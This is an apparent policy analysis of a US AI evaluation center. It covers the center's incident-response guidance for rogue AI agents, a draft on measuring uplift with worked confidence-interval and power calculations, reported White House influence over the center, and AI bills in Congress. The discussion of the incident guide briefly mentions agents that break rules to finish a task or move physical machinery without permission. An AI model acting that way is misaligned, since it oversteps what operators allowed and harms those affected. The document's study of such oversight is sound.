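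Early coverage in the trade press mostly summarized the ten practices. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) and some other commentary used the word "rogue", which can suggest that an agent has turned against its operator. The agencies' definition does not require such a motive, so it would include an agent that breaks a rule because it is trying too hard to finish its task.

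The sharpest criticism came from Parnes (2026), whose TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the guide is mainly for the organizations that run the agents, and a company whose network an agent has entered needs different information, starting with whose agent it was. The advice to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them helps only if the developer follows it. But a voluntary guide could not have given victims a right to information or compensation, whoever was running the center, because that would take a law or a contract.

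Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* extends the advice to operational technology (OT), the computers that control industrial equipment. It matches inventories, the detection of unusual activity and network visibility to the ten practices. The company sells monitoring for such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. The extension is still reasonable, because the agencies themselves give agents moving physical machinery without permission as an example of a control incident.

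### The draft on measuring uplift

The second document is a draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The center announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is accepting comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

Uplift depends on the people using a model, so it is harder to measure than the model's benchmark score. A model may answer many questions correctly and still be of little help to someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. An uplift study could show whether answers like GLM-5.2's on sensitive biology would help anyone, which the center's report on that model left open.

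Such a study is usually a randomized trial, like a trial of a new drug. The steps described here apply to randomized trials in general, and the draft may arrange them differently or recommend something more specific.

Before a study starts, researchers choose a task and define success. If the concern is a dangerous activity, they can substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, though the result may not fully carry over. They also decide whose uplift to measure, because a model may help beginners but hinder experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. That result is weak evidence about novices or later models.

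Researchers assign participants at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. The comparison group might have no help, an internet search engine or an older model, and this choice determines what the study measures. If the comparison group has no help, the model gets credit for information a search engine could have found. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The study measured how much Fable 5 helped compared with Opus 4.6, but could not measure how much either model helped compared with working alone.

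A comparison group without AI is also becoming hard to recruit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many software developers declined to join METR's second study, which began in August 2025, because they did not want to work without AI. The people who refuse are probably those who gain most from the tools, so a study without them would underestimate the average benefit. Random assignment can't correct this, because these people decline before anyone is assigned to a group.

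A study can record whether people finish a task, how long they take or how good their work is. METR's pilot gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4). But Becker and colleagues found their time records unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once, because it is unclear how to divide an hour among tasks that run at the same time.

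Measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing their main outcome in advance.

Any difference between the groups is partly luck, since one group may happen to contain more capable people. Results should therefore include a range as well as a single figure. The range is usually a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

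### An illustration

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps office workers find the error in a budget spreadsheet within an hour. In this invented example, they assign 40 people to work alone and 40 to work with the model. Twelve of the people working alone (30%) find the error, compared with 18 of those working with the model (45%).

The difference is 15 percentage points. With *n* people in each group, and success rates *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, the 95% interval is approximately

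(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*].

Here that gives

0.15 ± 1.96 × √[(0.45 × 0.55)/40 + (0.30 × 0.70)/40] ≈ 0.15 ± 0.21,

or from about −6 to +36 points. The study can't tell help from chance. The data fit a model that slightly hinders people, and they fit one that more than doubles their success rate.

Reporting this as "no uplift" would be a mistake. The mistake is harmless for a spreadsheet, but in a study of a dangerous skill, officials might conclude from the same numbers that a model was safe when the data could not exclude a large effect. Reporting a 15-point uplift without the interval would be the opposite mistake.

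The study was too small from the start. If the true rates were 30% and 45%, a trial with 40 people per group would find a statistically significant difference only about 29% of the time. Researchers call this probability the study's power. Many aim for 80%, which here would take about 160 people per group. J-PAL's *Quick guide to power calculations*, written for researchers planning randomized trials, treats the calculation as part of designing a study. If the larger trial found the same rates, its interval would run from about 5 to 25 points, half as wide as the smaller trial's because it would have four times as many people.

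Researchers can also plan around the smallest effect that would matter. Lakens discusses this approach, along with planning for a chosen level of precision, in *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Suppose an employer would buy the model only if it raised success by at least 10 points. The interval from −6 to +36 includes values on both sides of 10, so the study has not settled the question. The researchers should publish the interval, say that the result is inconclusive and, if the answer is worth the money, run a larger trial. They shouldn't keep adding people until the result becomes significant, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely unless the analysis allows for it.

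Larger trials are expensive for a center with a budget of $10 million a year. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first study and $50 in its second, and thought the lower pay had affected who took part. Paying 320 skilled people for eight hours each would alone cost $384,000 at the higher rate, nearly 4% of the center's annual budget, or $128,000 at the lower one. The center can afford to run only a few uplift studies itself, so it has a practical reason to want companies and universities to run them by a common method.

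No outside comments on the draft seem to have become public by 6 December, 12 days into the comment period. METR published its pilot six days after the draft but did not present it as a response.

### What the timing shows about the vacancy

The two documents show that the center could finish technical guidance and get it published without a permanent director. The incident guide came out 23 days before the Associated Press story of 8 November, and the uplift draft came out 16 days after it. The incident guide also needed agreement among three agencies. It had to use the administration's new term, "Super Intelligence", which was only 17 days old, so some of the final work must have taken place under Arvind Raman.

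It is less clear that either project began under him. The incident guide can be traced to the Action Plan and the May workshop. The uplift draft resembles the center's earlier draft on automated benchmarks, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The two announcements have similar titles, and the earlier draft covered only one type of evaluation, so the center may already have planned to cover others. It is not known when the center started writing the uplift draft, but technical drafts of this kind commonly take months, so a start before 20 July is plausible.

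The center also issued guidance during the earlier gap between directors. This table's dates for AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 are inferred from NIST's list of the center's updates, where both appear below the DeepSeek report of 1 May.

| Guidance | Published | Who led the center |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks | Early 2026 | No known permanent director |
| AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations | Before May 2026 | Probably no permanent director |
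| AI 800-4, on AI systems after deployment | Before May 2026 | Probably no permanent director |
| Incident guide | 16 October 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting |
| SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift | 24 November 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting |

The list has no comparable guidance from Fall's three months. That is probably because his tenure was so short, but it makes it hard to argue that such work depends on a permanent director. Other parts of NIST also issued guidance that autumn. On 9 November, NIST's cybersecurity program released a draft on attacks against AI systems in the same SP 2400 series (NIST, 2026).

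Guidance is the kind of work least likely to suffer from a vacancy. Specialists can write it over several months, it rarely requires a company's secrets, and it doesn't embarrass a developer or a foreign government by name. But it can't replace the missing assessments, because it doesn't evaluate particular models. The uplift draft may help readers judge a study of a model, but it doesn't tell them whether any particular model makes a dangerous task easier.

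The uplift draft will be a better test of the interim leadership after 22 February, when the center has to weigh the comments and decide what to change. That could take a while, since the center put one earlier set of guidelines through at least two public drafts when it was still the US AI Safety Institute.

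## The reported link to the White House and proposals for a firmer legal basis

While the center was finishing its two guidance documents, two news reports suggested that the White House was taking a more direct part in running it. On 12 October, Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. On 8 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement, in which the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

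### How well supported the reports are

The Associated Press relied on two former government officials who knew about the ongoing conversations. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The story doesn't identify the White House office or who made the request. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center and instead issued a general statement about its AI policy, which neither confirmed nor denied the account.

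A White House official told The Information about the October plan. According to Reuters, the three officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. The White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

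The two stories may describe the same arrangement at different stages, but this is an inference. Kratsios and Cairncross ran separate offices, but the Associated Press mentions only one, and moving three people is a bigger step than asking them to report informally. Still, a current White House official and two former officials gave similar accounts to different news organizations, so some kind of direct link to the White House probably exists.

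The White House's involvement began before the July vacancy. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the two men to co-manage the center, possibly in response to the earlier gap in leadership. The invitation was already in place during most or all of Chris Fall's three months.

### How an informal line differs from a transfer

A formal transfer would move the center, its staff and its money to another part of the government. Lutnick can reorganize the center within his department fairly easily, because Congress has not established the center in law. Moving its budget to the White House would be harder, because Congress gives that money to NIST, and an agency generally needs legal authority to shift its funds to another agency.

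The government can also lend employees through a detail, in which they keep their jobs and salaries at their home agency but temporarily work under someone else. The October plan for the three officials may have been a detail, which would explain how the White House could move them without moving the center.

The center's employees still formally work for NIST, and Arvind Raman is still their acting director. But under an informal reporting line to the White House, they may brief officials there first, take requests from them or show them drafts.

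If the Cyber team found that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, under the formal chain the team would tell Raman, who would tell Lutnick, who would tell the White House. With an informal line, the team might call the White House directly, and Raman might hear of the finding only after someone there had decided what to do. A direct call would be faster, which could matter if the model was days from release. But Raman and Lutnick would still be officially responsible for a decision neither had made, and Congress might have no written order to ask about.

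An informal reporting line can also disappear when the people involved leave. Cairncross was leaving by 20 November, reportedly because Stephen Miller, the president's chief of staff, had argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting National Cyber Director. If the October plan went ahead, three of the center's senior officials now have an acting supervisor at the White House as well as an acting director at NIST.

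The upheaval went beyond Cairncross's office. Susie Wiles, Miller's predecessor, had spent eight months coordinating the many agencies working on AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. The center's staff may therefore have had to deal with more White House officials in the autumn and been less sure which of them could make a decision.

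### Whether an acting director makes the center easier to direct

No source shows that the lack of a permanent director gave the White House more influence over the center, but there is a reasonable argument that it did. Raman has a much larger agency to run and may have little time to contest a request from the White House. A dispute over the center could also damage the rest of NIST, which depends on the administration for its budget proposals and approval of its plans. A director who ran only the center would have less to lose and more reason to defend its independence.

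Staff may also turn to the White House for practical reasons. If a team needs a quick decision and Raman is busy with semiconductor research, an available White House official in effect fills in as director. The reported "coordination problems" would fit this explanation, but they would equally fit a disagreement between the White House and Lutnick's department, which a new director would not have solved.

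The center's earlier experience weakens the argument, because the White House could evidently direct the center even when it had a director. The White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns within days, even though Burns had a permanent appointment. While Fall was director, Cairncross and other officials told the center to pause its public reports. The vacancy may still have made White House direction easier, but Raman, as NIST's Senate-confirmed director, has some standing that Fall lacked.

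### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump also made Clayton the administration's "AI czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

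The Force is supposed to carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the White House and six frontier model developers. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

American finance offers a model for such a body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization, writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel those who break the rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, supervises it and approves its rules. This model depends on a regulator with legal powers to back the private body, and the center has no such powers over AI developers.

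The table shows what is known of the center's connection to each body.

| Body or agreement | Who leads it or takes part | Connection to the center |
|---|---|---|
| White House science office | Michael Kratsios | Lutnick invited Kratsios to co-manage the center; three of its officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross until November, then Kirsten Davies (acting) | Same as for the science office, at least under Cairncross |
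| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | No publicly known formal role for the center |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | The White House and six developers | No publicly known formal role for the center |
| Voluntary testing framework under the June executive order | Several agencies, including the NSA | The center takes part in testing models before release |

The center would be well placed to support the accord, since it already has testing agreements with five developers. It could check whether the companies keep their promises or give a self-regulatory organization methods for doing so. But Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

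The White House mentioned the Force in its statement to the Associated Press, along with a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of outside science advisers. It did not explain how either would relate to the center. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has suggested priorities for the Force that include the security of open-weight models. The center's assessments of Chinese models would be useful for that, even without a formal role for the center.

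### The fear that officials will soften findings

Some critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might be politicizing decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They feared officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for independence, saying she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

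The government has already muted the center to some extent. The Commerce Department removed the page about the center's testing agreements in May, and officials paused its public reports in June. Both happened before the reported informal line to the White House, so the new arrangement did not cause them, but they are evidence of what the White House and the department were willing to do.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but interference would be hard to detect. Officials could choose which models the center tests, drop an awkward subject, rewrite a summary or delay a report until a model has been on sale for months, all without changing a score. The center protected its DeepSeek V4 Pro report against one form of interference by committing to its benchmarks in advance. It published its Kimi K3 findings jointly with the British institute, which would presumably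 have objected to changes in shared results. As far as the public can tell, a confidential report on an American model has neither protection.

The center's work since October offers almost no evidence of whether its findings have been softened. Its last model assessment came out on 17 September, before either news report, and its guidance on incidents and uplift contains no findings about a named developer. An unfavorable public report on an American model would be good evidence against the critics, but the center was not publishing such reports before the vacancy either.

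Political influence could also work against some AI companies, a possibility that critics may overlook. The administration had a public dispute with Anthropic and restricted two of its models in June. Officials hostile to Anthropic might want harsher findings about it and gentler ones about its competitors. The center's evaluations reportedly had little effect on the June decision, which suggests that the White House can also ignore findings it doesn't want. If it ignores findings rather than changing them, other agencies still have an accurate record to use.

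### The hope of more prominence and money

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. They have a point about prominence, since the White House relied on the center more over the summer and the October plan was meant to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. A finding that reaches Kratsios the same day is more likely to affect a decision than one that takes a week to pass through the Commerce Department.

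But the officials' prominence does not necessarily extend to the center. If three senior people leave an organization with six small teams, the remaining staff lose much of their management. The center already lacks a permanent director and was not hiring in late September. It might find it harder to finish its tests, even though the White House would gain expert advisers.

There is no sign yet of more money. The Associated Press still gave the center's budget as $10 million in November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation to the White House officials. The unchanged figure doesn't settle whether the White House wants a stronger center, because Congress sets federal budgets and usually takes months to do so. Better evidence will come with the president's next budget request, due in early 2027, when the White House can ask Congress for a large increase.

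The two views are compatible because the center could gain influence inside the government while publishing less. Officials who use its findings to make decisions often prefer to keep them private. Much of the disagreement is about whether the center exists mainly to advise the White House or also to inform the public.

### OpenAI's call for more support

By August, before either report about the White House, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. More money could pay for uplift studies, more computing power and salaries closer to those of AI companies, which might also make it easier to recruit a director.

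A larger budget would not change how the director is chosen or removed. Lutnick could still appoint one by announcement, and the White House could still demand a resignation. The center could even become more cautious, since it would have more to lose by displeasing the officials who propose its funding.

OpenAI would benefit from a well-funded center, which could test its models faster and lend credibility to its safety claims. That doesn't make its request for a better-equipped center wrong. A company that wanted weak scrutiny would have little reason to make such a request unless it expected the center to be lenient.

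### An independent clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia take a different approach. Their main concern is that AI companies either test their own models or choose the outside firms that do. They published the memo on 28 September, about six weeks before the Associated Press story, so it was not a response to the reported White House link.

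Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to oversee private auditors. It would set minimum standards and accredit the firms that met them. AI developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would then assign an auditor to each job, so an auditor could not win more work by pleasing the developer. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing, in which outside auditors check company accounts under the supervision of an independent board. Their proposal is stricter in one respect, because companies normally choose their own financial auditors.

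Neutral assignment is needed. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work, but there are many questions about the evaluators' independence and the quality of the science, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). The clearinghouse would improve independence more than scientific quality, because random or neutral assignment doesn't help much if none of the available auditors has a reliable test.

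The opt-in fees are a weakness. If participation is also voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can stay out, just as they can decline the center's own agreements. Private auditors may also lack the center's access to classified expertise, so they would probably supplement its work rather than replace it.

The clearinghouse would be a separate body, so it would not change how the government chooses or removes the center's director. It would make the director's position matter less, because a White House official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence a private auditor as well as a federal office. But officials could still pressure the clearinghouse, for instance over which firms to accredit.

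Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because they think the courts have made independent federal agencies harder to sustain. They cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. They also cite *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case that arose from Trump's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency Congress designed to be independent of the president. The Federation of American Scientists expects such rulings to "significantly" erode neutral technical oversight by the government.

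### The bills before Congress in December

Three proposals in Congress would go further than OpenAI or the clearinghouse memo. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

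| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Why the regulator's leadership would matter |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Without fixed standards, more may depend on the leader's judgment |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A vacancy could delay releases or leave them to an acting official |
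| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators would need someone to support them in disputes with a company |

The last column is an inference from the powers each proposal would create. Those powers would make the choice of director much more important. The center can only advise a developer, but a regulator could stop a product worth billions of dollars, so companies and the White House would both have stronger reasons to influence whoever ran the regulator.

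If a regulator were put in the Commerce Department, how the center's director is chosen or removed would depend on whether the regulator absorbed the center. If it did, the regulator's own appointment rules would apply. Otherwise, Lutnick could go on appointing the director as before.

The Constitution allows two main ways to fill such a post. The president can nominate someone for the Senate to confirm, or, for a lower-ranking officer, Congress can leave the choice to the president alone or to the head of a department. A regulator's leader who answered to the Commerce Secretary might count as lower-ranking, so Senate confirmation isn't guaranteed. If Congress required it, the 210-day limit on acting officials would apply, and senators could question a nominee in public. Vacancies could also last longer. Democrats will control the Senate from January, as Matishak notes, and might reject Trump's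 nominees.

Congress has less control over removal. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. A director with the power to block AI models would probably be in the same position, so none of the three proposals could protect the director's job simply by requiring good cause for removal.

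Congress can still make a removal slower and more visible. The director of the Census Bureau, which is also in the Commerce Department, has a five-year term and must have relevant experience. The president can fire the director but has to give Congress the reasons in writing 60 days beforehand. A similar rule for the center would have forced the White House to explain Burns's removal but would not have prevented it. A fixed term alone offers little protection. Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, partway through a four-year term, on the day the bureau published a weak jobs report.

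A more modest law could adopt the Census Bureau's rules without creating a regulator. The obvious place for them is the bipartisan bill to write the center into law, which Maria Cantwell raised with Raman in March. That bill would leave testing voluntary, so it might attract more Republicans than one that let the government block models.

These proposals are unlikely to help with the present vacancy. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law as soon as the new Congress met, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in mid-2028. Lutnick could appoint a permanent director long before then without any new law.
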